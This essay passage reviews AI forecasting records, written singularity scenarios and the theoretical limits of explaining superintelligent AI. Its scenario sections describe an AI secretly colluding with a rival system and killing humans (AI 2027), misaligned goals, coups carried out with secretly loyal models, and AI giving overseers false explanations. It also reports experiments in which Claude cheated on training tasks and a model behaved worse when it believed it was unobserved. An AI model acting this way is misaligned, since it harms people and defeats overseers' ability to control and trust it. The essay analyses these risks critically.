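Todd says that "almost everyone" underestimated progress, but there were exceptions. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, people who follow AI closely made predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. The respondents weren't a cross-section of experts, and according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey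 was meant to track a view of the future in which AI automates its own research and becomes dangerous.

Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found a worse record among prominent public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September came true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was wrong to forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic's own model had come close to that share of the company's code by May 2026, so he was early even for his own firm, though not wildly. Five predictions are too few to show that any forecaster is consistently a year early, which a planner could allow for. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which favours extreme ones.

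### Forecasts of social effects

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, but hospitals still employ them. To predict what would happen to the profession, he needed to know more than how well a machine could read a scan, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for mistakes.

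Forecasters have done better when they predicted that little would happen. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. This success shows less skill than it seems to, because someone who always predicts no change will be right about employment every year until a large change comes. In the institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue.

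Some forecasts of social change erred in the other direction. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected the public to pay more attention to AI in 2025 than it did. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checked the predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up well. He foresaw that programs that predict text would become chatbots and then agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training runs. But most of his predictions about politics, international relations and culture failed.

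Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast AI's abilities by extending a straight line on a graph, even when the result sounded like science fiction, but parliamentary decisions and wars don't follow such a trend. As AI becomes more powerful, its future depends more on governments and voters, so people who earned their reputations by predicting test scores may be poor guides to that future. This is plausible, but it rests largely on one author's predictions, and politics was already hard to forecast before AI.

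### Why the record says little about a singularity

Forecasters learn how much to trust themselves by making many similar predictions and checking the results. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can count how often it rained, and if it rained on only 40 of them, she knows she was overconfident. There has been no singularity, so no one can check forecasts of what follows one in this way.

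We might learn little about which group forecasts better even once the outcome is known. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100 at 99.62%, and the AI specialists put it at 97%. If 2100 arrives and AI has not caused extinction, an observer who began by trusting both groups equally should favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose view of those risks deserves extra weight. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress therefore don't prove that they were wrong about extinction. The mistakes do matter to anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress, because LEAP's experts consider a catastrophe by 2100 five times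 as likely if progress is rapid.

Half of the forecasts in the LEAP panel's table can also never be checked against results, because they assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030, and progress can't be both. Forecasts of a policy's effects have the same problem. If governments slow AI development and no disaster follows, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

AI systems may soon do most forecasting themselves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions ("if this, then what?") as a remaining challenge. The institute already publishes AI-made estimates of catastrophic risks on a dashboard. These estimates cost much less than a panel of experts, and researchers can update them whenever the news changes,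 but neither AI systems nor people have a past singularity to learn from.

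## Written scenarios: from shared abundance to loss of human control

Someone writing a scenario has to explain how its outcome would happen, whereas a panellist can give a 10% chance of catastrophe without explaining it. The best-known scenarios trace a series of events from more capable AI to a changed society, so readers can test each step and ask what evidence would disprove it.

### Abundance

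Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes what might happen if everything went right. He assumes that "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a system more capable than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He doesn't expect it to transform the world in days, because cells take time to grow and laboratories take time to build. His most detailed argument concerns medicine:

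1. A few discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes.
2. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. They had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. They seem to have been short of insight rather than equipment.
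3. Millions of AI researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times faster.
4. Drugs that work very well need smaller trials than drugs that barely work, so the new treatments could reach patients in about a year.

In Amodei's scenario, medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The advances would include the end of most cancers and mental illness, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years.

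Amodei's argument depends mostly on the second step, and CRISPR is an example chosen with hindsight. Discoveries that had to wait for a better microscope may be as common as ideas that scientists overlooked for 25 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also expect a century of progress in a decade, think drug development would speed up less than other fields. Amodei's argument would fail if AI systems equalled the best biologists for several years and major discoveries came no faster.

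He is less confident that everyone would share the benefits. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. But at that rate an income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the full decade to get close to China's level. Population growth would delay this further.

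Amodei also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would help secret police as readily as reformers. The good outcome he describes therefore depends on a coalition of democracies taking the lead in AI and sharing the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes a smoother transition. AI speeds up AI research and earns money that pays for more data centres. Eventually, robots mine the ore, drive the lorries and run the factories that make more robots. Whole classes of jobs disappear, but the world gets rich so quickly that governments can consider policies that were never possible before. People adapt and soon see each new wonder as routine.

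The change would be gentle only if people adapted about as fast as the machines improved. Altman cites as precedent the new jobs people found after the industrial revolution. Allen and Crafts disagree about how far British workers' earnings lagged behind output, but by both economists' figures the lag lasted for decades. Altman's forecast that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has come true in mathematics, but this is little evidence of how well society will cope, because the forecast was about AI's ability.

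Altman also makes abundance depend on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. Companies would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't explain how to do either. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to reassure readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

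Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), expects people to become part of superintelligence. In his scenario, AI reaches human level by 2029 as computing gets cheaper, and medicine then starts to improve as fast as computing does. In the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels connect the brain to computers elsewhere, and by 2045 this has multiplied human intelligence a millionfold.

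In Kurzweil's account, people merge with machines, which leaves no separate machine to control. But this would offer no protection in the years before the merger if AI far surpassed people while brain implants were still rare medical devices. That could happen because AI can improve through a software update, while a brain implant needs surgery or something like it, years of safety trials and a willing patient. Altman also expects a slow merger, but thinks many people will choose to go on living much as they do now.

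### Amodei's second essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei keeps his definition of powerful AI but asks what could go wrong. He imagines a new country of 50 million geniuses and lists five dangers. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill people. A government or company might use them to seize power. Even if the geniuses were peaceful, they might put most people out of work. The speed of change might also cause unforeseen harm.

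He worries more about biological weapons than about any other terrorist use of AI. At present, someone able to release a plague is probably a trained scientist with a career to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill. An AI model that could guide anyone through the work would give them that skill.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that human labour would lose its value in the long run, but he expected comparative advantage to protect workers for a while. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she earns more in court than she would save by typing. In the second essay, Amodei argues that this protection fails if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Explaining the task to the secretary might then cost more than having a machine do it. He warns that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within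 one to five years.

Amodei still rejects a halt. He argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would instead deny China advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. This plan assumes that the lead is real and that companies would use it for safety instead of racing one another. It would fail if China soon made enough good chips of its own. Amodei objects to a halt partly because he sees no way to enforce one, so his case would weaken if rival governments found a reliable way to check that each had stopped.

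### Sudden loss of control

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over coding, and later most of its research.
2. China steals one of the models, and each country now fears that slowing down would let the other win.
3. By autumn, AI research is moving about 50 times faster than people could manage alone. The newest system has goals that its makers didn't intend, and they can't follow its work.
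4. Staff find evidence that the system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee carries on, the American system makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and people let the machines build a robot economy. In 2030 the machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the committee switches to a system whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control, though this still leaves a handful of people in command of a superintelligence.

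*AI 2027* depends most on its 50-fold speed-up, which a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent, as Davidson pointed out. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. That is close to the story's figure for OpenBrain at that time, although the two measures differ. The evidence therefore can't yet distinguish *AI 2027* from a much slower future. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company and progress was still only three or four times faster, the central part of the story would be wrong.

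The authors revise their dates as evidence comes in. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said he now put the crucial date around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The next month, a new version of their model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old version had, mainly because they expected AI that could do only part of the research to speed it up less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals. They train the system until it behaves well, and it keeps whatever goals produced that behaviour. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but people now enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence's goals would probably be just as far from what its trainers intended, and it could pursue them using the energy and materials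 that people need. People would lose the conflict and have no second chance. The book includes a story about how this might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident only about how it ends.

Yudkowsky and Soares need to show more than that training is imperfect. Parents and schools also shape children imperfectly, yet most adults don't want to kill everyone else. They have to show that goals which are roughly right in a weak system become disastrous in a very powerful one. Their argument would be weaker if AI systems kept behaving well after they became much more capable and had real opportunities to defy people. But they could reply that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to overpower people, which makes their claim very hard to refute in time.

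Amodei thinks they are too sure. In his view, AI models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. But he accepts a weaker version of the worry, that training can go wrong in strange ways and some of the results could be dangerous.

His own examples support both sides. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat in training tasks that made cheating possible. Claude cheated anyway, concluded that it must be a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was allowed. The simple fix is encouraging, but few people would have predicted it or the problem. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was testing it, and its behaviour got worse, so good test results are weak evidence against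 Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The arithmetic of a detailed story

The worst ending of *AI 2027* requires at least six things to happen by 2030: AI must automate research, the research must speed up enormously, the system must acquire dangerous goals, the company must carry on despite the warning, the machines must defeat everyone, and all of this must fit into about five years. If a reader thinks each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, every page will seem plausible, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 70% a step, it falls to about 12%.

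People tend to judge a specific scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. The AI Impacts survey showed signs of this, since the median answer to its narrower question about extinction was higher than the median answer to its broader question. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The typical estimate for both events was more than three times as high as for the break in relations alone.

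The outcome of an unlikely scenario can still be likely, because other scenarios may lead to it too. If there were five independent routes to a loss of control, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%. Evidence that China is unlikely to steal a model in February 2027 therefore makes the scenario in *AI 2027* less likely, but lowers the overall risk of losing control only slightly.

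The same arithmetic weakens the good scenarios. Amodei's abundance requires the world to avoid all five of his dangers. With a 90% chance of avoiding each, the chance of avoiding all five is 59%. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the details of their story, but it still has several steps. A reader who is 90% sure of each of three claims, that training can't instil the right goals, that the wrong ones would be deadly, and that nobody could stop the machine, should be only 73% sure of the conclusion, well short of the certainty in their title.

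These probabilities are only illustrations. A critic can misuse this method to make almost anything look unlikely, by dividing it into 20 steps and forgetting that the early steps make the later ones more probable. For instance, if AI research became 50 times faster, it would be much more likely that the staff could no longer follow it.

### Seizure of power by a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a danger that could exist even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. The paper starts from the fact that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that could fight, administer and plan would remove the need for the consent of soldiers, officials and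 engineers.

The paper identifies three ways to get such machines. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. An insider at an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly, and that loyalty might persist after the army or civil service adopted the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons, break into computers and plan the takeover.

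All three depend on machines replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and on this happening before anyone else has comparable machines. The danger would be much smaller if several companies had equally capable systems, if outsiders could reliably detect hidden loyalties, or if armies kept enough human soldiers to block an illegal order.

Amodei shares this fear. He worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, then democracies that compete in AI, and he also lists AI companies such as his own. He adds that a balance of power between countries might not help their citizens, because each government could still be too strong for its own people to resist.

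Amodei's remedy increases one of the risks that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A coalition with enough of a lead to contain every rival would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. He recognises this tension and calls for strict limits on surveillance and propaganda at home, but those limits would have to bind the people who controlled the most powerful machines in the world.

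### Slow loss of control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a coup, a rebellion or even a sudden advance in AI. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A city has coffee shops because its residents want coffee and earn money to buy it. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

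The decline they describe could begin with ordinary business decisions. A firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Minimum wages and payroll taxes add to the incentive because they apply to people but not to machines. Young people stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, so human skills become scarcer and employers turn to AI even sooner. Managers then hand over decisions about hiring and investment too, because supervising the machines would slow things down. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.

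The losses could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice or stop a loss of human control because each defence depends on institutions that AI is also weakening. For instance, voters might demand a law to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend that wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

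The central assumption is that governments would stop serving people once they no longer needed them. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test. Saudi Arabia's government has long relied mainly on oil revenue and gives its citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs its people's work, so we can't tell from its example what would happen if that need disappeared too. The theory would look much weaker if labour's share of income fell steeply for 20 years and governments still did what voters wanted.

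The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another slow route, which ends in collapse instead of a thriving economy without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "perfect storm", in which AI assistants manipulate the people who use them, while AI also weakens digital and biological security, spreads surveillance, destroys trust, disrupts the economy and erodes rights. None of these harms would be fatal alone, but together they leave society unable to withstand a shock that it would once have survived. Her account depends on the harms building up faster than people can repair them, so the collapse might never happen if societies kept recovering, as banks and hospitals do after most cyberattacks.

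### Where the good and bad accounts differ

| | Abundance | Sudden loss of control | Seizure of power by a few | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How capable does AI become?** | Better than people at nearly everything | Far better than people, and quickly | Good enough to replace soldiers and officials | Better than people at most jobs, perhaps slowly |
| **Does it adopt human aims?** | Yes, those of people in general | No | Yes, but only those of a small group | Individual systems may, but the economy as a whole drifts away from them |
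| **Who owns or controls it?** | Many users, or a coalition of democracies | Companies and governments at first, then the AI itself | A ruler, official or company insider | Companies and governments, which leave more and more decisions to AI |
| **Do people keep bargaining power?** | Through votes and public policy, and perhaps through new kinds of work | No | No, because the rulers no longer need them | They lose it bit by bit |

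All these accounts assume that AI will do most of the work that people do now. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology gives reason to doubt this. The accounts of good and bad outcomes are more alike than their tone suggests. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and fears that the social contract may fail if that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on the same premise.

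The optimistic accounts therefore lack a convincing explanation of what would make owners and governments share the wealth once people have lost the power to strike. Amodei appeals to philanthropy, taxation and the self-interest of billionaires, who he thinks would otherwise face a worse tax "designed by a mob". But billionaires need to fear a mob only until they can defend themselves with machines. Altman expects people to keep creating work for one another because they care about other people and not much about machines. That may preserve jobs for musicians and nurses, but it gives them little leverage over the owners of data centres.

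Solving the alignment problem would remove the main cause of a machine takeover, but it might help a dictator by making his machines more obedient. A policy against one danger can increase another. For example, a government that had read only *AI 2027* might put all advanced AI under a single authority and create the conditions for a coup.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the slow scenarios implausible because hardly anyone in them fights back. Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. In both her account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, each harm makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts the harm. Jedlička thinks large-scale job losses would instead produce political movements, perhaps pitting "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depended on the technology against "anti-AI radicals".

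Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Protesters against AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Hollywood writers won limits on AI by striking in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

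Resistance might even come before the technology does. Jedlička defines a "social singularity" as a rupture in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. He compares it to a run on a bank. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. By contrast, if enough people believed a singularity was coming, they might stop it, which would make the prediction false.

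Some of the scenarios already partly answer him. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why public opposition might fail, and Jedlička notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest in Washington, but events move too fast for the protest to change anything. In his 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that movements to opt out of AI would fade because people who complain about a new technology usually end up using it.

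Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist, but not that they succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The factories kept their machines. Hollywood's writers did better, but at a time when studios still needed people to write scripts.

Nuclear power is a better precedent for him. Amodei himself says that collective political decisions have held it back, while individuals eventually adopt most consumer products. Public opposition led Germany to close all its reactors, but France kept most of its own and China built many more. A revolt against AI might likewise halt it in some countries and not in others. Jedlička expects such divergence, and criticises the slow scenarios for assuming that AI would spread similarly everywhere.

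Timing matters more than he acknowledges. People have the most power to stop AI while the economy still needs them, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. A revolt could succeed if it began when people only expected mass unemployment, but it might come too late if they waited until it happened. His idea of a social singularity is therefore more persuasive than the comparison with the Luddites, who were reacting to machines that employers had already installed. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect trying to cause such a rupture, since they wrote their book to win support for an international ban.

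There may also be less resistance than Jedlička's history suggests. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, which counts against Altman's claim that people don't care much about machines. People who had grown up with AI companions might defend them. Jedlička accepts this and says AI could produce both loyalty and revolt. He gives no probabilities and doesn't say how strong a protest must be to change the course of events. His critique is a good reason to doubt that any slow decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show where the conflict would lead.

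### Who gains from telling these stories

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan also treats predictions about AI as a political force, but he asks who benefits from them. O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of superintelligence while building it make themselves look indispensable. If the technology could save or destroy humanity, its makers can justify enormous investment and present democratic debate as a dangerous delay. The warnings also draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement a computer directs and moderators who view images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them out.

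His best example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. When it removed him, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The charge fits Altman and Amodei best, and others besides O'Sullivan have made it. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and Quartz describes Amodei as speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". The charge fits the other authors less well. Yudkowsky and Soares want to close down the industry, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to limit what its leaders can do. O'Sullivan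 replies that philanthropists fund much of this research, so the researchers gain money and influence too. That is true of some of them, as it is of most academic work.

An author's motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. O'Sullivan's theory is also hard to test, because he treats a company's warnings as marketing, while silence would presumably look like negligence. One possible test is whether a company accepts costs it could avoid. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, which is a real expense but small compared with what the company hopes to earn.

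Some of O'Sullivan's evidence is out of date. He argues that since the middle of the last century, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date keeps slipping. That is a fair description of the early forecasts, but most forecasts in recent years have been too cautious about AI's abilities. He also cites an American executive order as proof that governments put future dangers ahead of present ones, although President Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared.

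His criticism of inevitability is much stronger. The arrival of superintelligence depends on investors, engineers and governments who could choose differently, but executives often speak as if it were coming whatever anyone decides. Amodei calls stopping AI "fundamentally untenable" and says that if one company doesn't build it, others soon will. Every company can use that argument to justify continuing, and together they make it true. Yet Amodei also wants Washington to slow China down by blocking chip sales, so he accepts that political decisions can change how fast the technology arrives.

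## Theory: could a superintelligence be beyond human understanding?

In *AI 2027*, the staff of OpenBrain can't follow what their newest system is doing. Better tools might have solved that problem, but some theorists claim that people couldn't understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could read every step. They support this with a comparison to animals, a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and a theorem about computer programs.

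### People and goldfish

Vinge explained the claim by imagining a time machine that brought Mark Twain to 1997, in a passage that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He thought someone could explain the modern world to Twain within a day or two, and that Twain would love it, but that a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected people to be in the goldfish's position after a singularity.

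The comparison shows that there are two kinds of gap, but gives no reason to think that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be like the one between people and goldfish. Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have a general language that can express a huge range of claims, including claims about minds very different from their own. Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between such general systems and much more restricted ones. A superintelligence would be on the same side of that line as people.

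This makes the comparison much weaker, although it doesn't prove that people could understand everything. There might be another threshold above language that people can't see, just as goldfish can't see the one above them. But nobody has described what would lie beyond such a threshold.

Hanson was also defending the fairly modest claim that people could understand the general nature of a more intelligent mind. Understanding why it makes a particular decision is harder. For example, a programmer may know exactly how a chess program searches for moves and still not see why it gave up its queen.

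Hanson added that groups can understand things that none of their members do. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, for example, but thousands together can design one and trace its faults, because the work can be split into largely separate parts. The engine designers need to know how much weight the wing can carry, but not how it is riveted together. A superintelligence's plan might not split so easily. Suppose it depended on 10,000 facts, any two of which might affect each other. If 100 specialists each studied 100 of the facts, they would examine only about 1% of the possible pairs.

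Vinge himself suggested a different possibility in his reply to Hanson. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's, but it would draw on a vast amount of processing that it wasn't aware of. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might find such a mind easy to talk to, but it might not be able to explain how it reached its conclusions, just as most people can't explain how they recognise a face.

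In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he repeated the goldfish comparison but said the gap might not matter if people became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended "to ride that curve" and expected to find the change quite clear. Enhancement would help only the people who had it, and only if it kept up with AI.

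### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* includes a short version of his argument:

1. A brain, like a general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. Speed and memory are therefore the only limits that a brain's hardware places on thought.
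3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Some concepts might seem to need special hardware that humans lack. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might grasp things that are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. But that hardware would only be carrying out a computation, so an artificial device connected to a human brain could do the same job.

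Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed so easily. He pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey were at the lowest level, where people can't perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said these people could learn quantum computing if they first learned the culture that the subject belongs to. He attributed the difference between people to what they have learned and want to learn, except in cases of serious brain dysfunction. This is hard to test, because anyone who has failed to learn a subject might have succeeded with a different upbringing.

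Readers raised other objections in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. One was that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory, which no person has. A shortage of memory can limit what a person can think, because someone who can hold only part of an idea in mind can't see how the whole fits together. Another reader objected that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With endless paper and time, a person could follow the instructions for an enormous calculation and still not understand the answer.

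Deutsch argues that computers extend human understanding just as pencil and paper have. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One reader replied that the pencil helped because Einstein could take the important results back into his head and reason further with them. This seems right, and it means that a computer extends a person's understanding only if its results are small enough for the person to take in.

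Lack of time may be the hardest limit to overcome. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 44 million words a year, so an explanation of ten billion words would take her about 228 years. A thousand readers could split it up and finish in under three months, but each would know only a thousandth of the explanation. Splitting it up also works only if the later parts make sense to someone who hasn't read the earlier ones.

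Deutsch may therefore be right about what people could understand with unlimited help, but an overseer has to understand a decision before it takes effect. The reader who discussed Einstein's pencil accepted that a gradually enhanced version of himself might come to understand anything. But he doubted that this future self could explain it to his present self, any more than he could explain semiconductor physics to himself as a small child.

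### Yampolskiy's dilemma

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that some of a superintelligence's decisions could not be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Its example is a mortgage lender's AI that considers 100 facts about each applicant. If the AI reported all 100 facts and every setting in its network, the explanation would be accurate but useless to the applicant. She would understand an explanation that named only the one or two most important facts, but it would leave out other facts that contributed to the decision and without which the decision might have been different.

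To show that a cleverer explanation can't always avoid the problem, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only six shorter ones: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A program therefore can't give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length, so no method can compress every file, and none can shorten more than about one string in a thousand by more than ten digits.

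But nearly all those strings are random, unlike a useful AI's decisions. A program of a few lines can produce the first million digits of pi, even though they look random. An AI system can make good decisions only because the world contains regularities, and people may be able to describe those regularities briefly. Yampolskiy's argument therefore shows that some possible decisions have no short explanation, but it does not show that these include the decisions people care about.

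He adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes have to reject the best one. People might accept this drawback. For example, a hospital might prefer a slightly less effective treatment plan if its doctors could follow the reasons for it.

Yampolskiy also cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof, and treats an explanation as a kind of proof. This argument is less convincing, because any decision an AI system makes comes from a finite series of calculations. There could always be a complete record of those calculations, even if nobody had time to read it.

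Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a more exact version of the dilemma. They measure the complexity of a task by the length of the shortest program that could produce the right answer from the question. Leaving out some small terms, they proved that on average

uncertainty + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Here "uncertainty" is how much the AI leaves open about the right answer, and the explanation has to describe the AI's behaviour completely. If the right answers have an average complexity of a million bits and the AI's uncertainty is 200,000 bits, the explanation needs at least 800,000 bits. That is about the length of 17,000 English words, though probably far harder to read.

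The inequality sets only a minimum length for an explanation, and a real one could be much longer. For the mortgage lender, that minimum is close to zero, because a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit to state. The inequality matters more for an AI that writes long, complicated answers.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any explanation much simpler than an AI system must differ from it on some inputs. A single error among billions would satisfy this result, so, like Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability, it rules out only perfection. Rao also found that explanations can be far simpler if they only have to cover a limited range of cases. For example, the lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed £5,000 less. This explanation leaves out most of the network but can still be exactly true, and the lender could test it by rerunning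 her application with the new figure.

### Understanding without a complete account

People can understand something without a complete account of it. A mechanic knows that burning fuel expands and pushes a piston without tracking individual molecules, and an economist can explain why a frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee without knowing who drinks it. These accounts leave out almost all the detail, but they are good enough for repairing an engine or deciding how much coffee to store. Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

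It can be hard to know which parts of a system matter. For years, software in many Volkswagen diesel cars fully controlled their emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Regulators understood how diesel engines worked, but that didn't show them what the software was doing. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could give people simple, believable but false explanations adapted to each listener.

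A superintelligence's reasoning might also have no simple description. We can describe an engine in terms of pistons and valves because engineers build it from parts with separate jobs. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) argues that current neural networks have no such structure, and calls for new methods that would make AI understandable at a higher level of abstraction. If Erden is right, the problem comes from how engineers build AI, and greater intelligence need not make it worse. Cammarata's work suggests that even current networks may be more orderly than Erden thinks.

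### Rice's theorem

Under Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program. Yampolskiy cites this as evidence that AI is unpredictable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI safety, on the grounds that safety depends on what a system does rather than on its source code.

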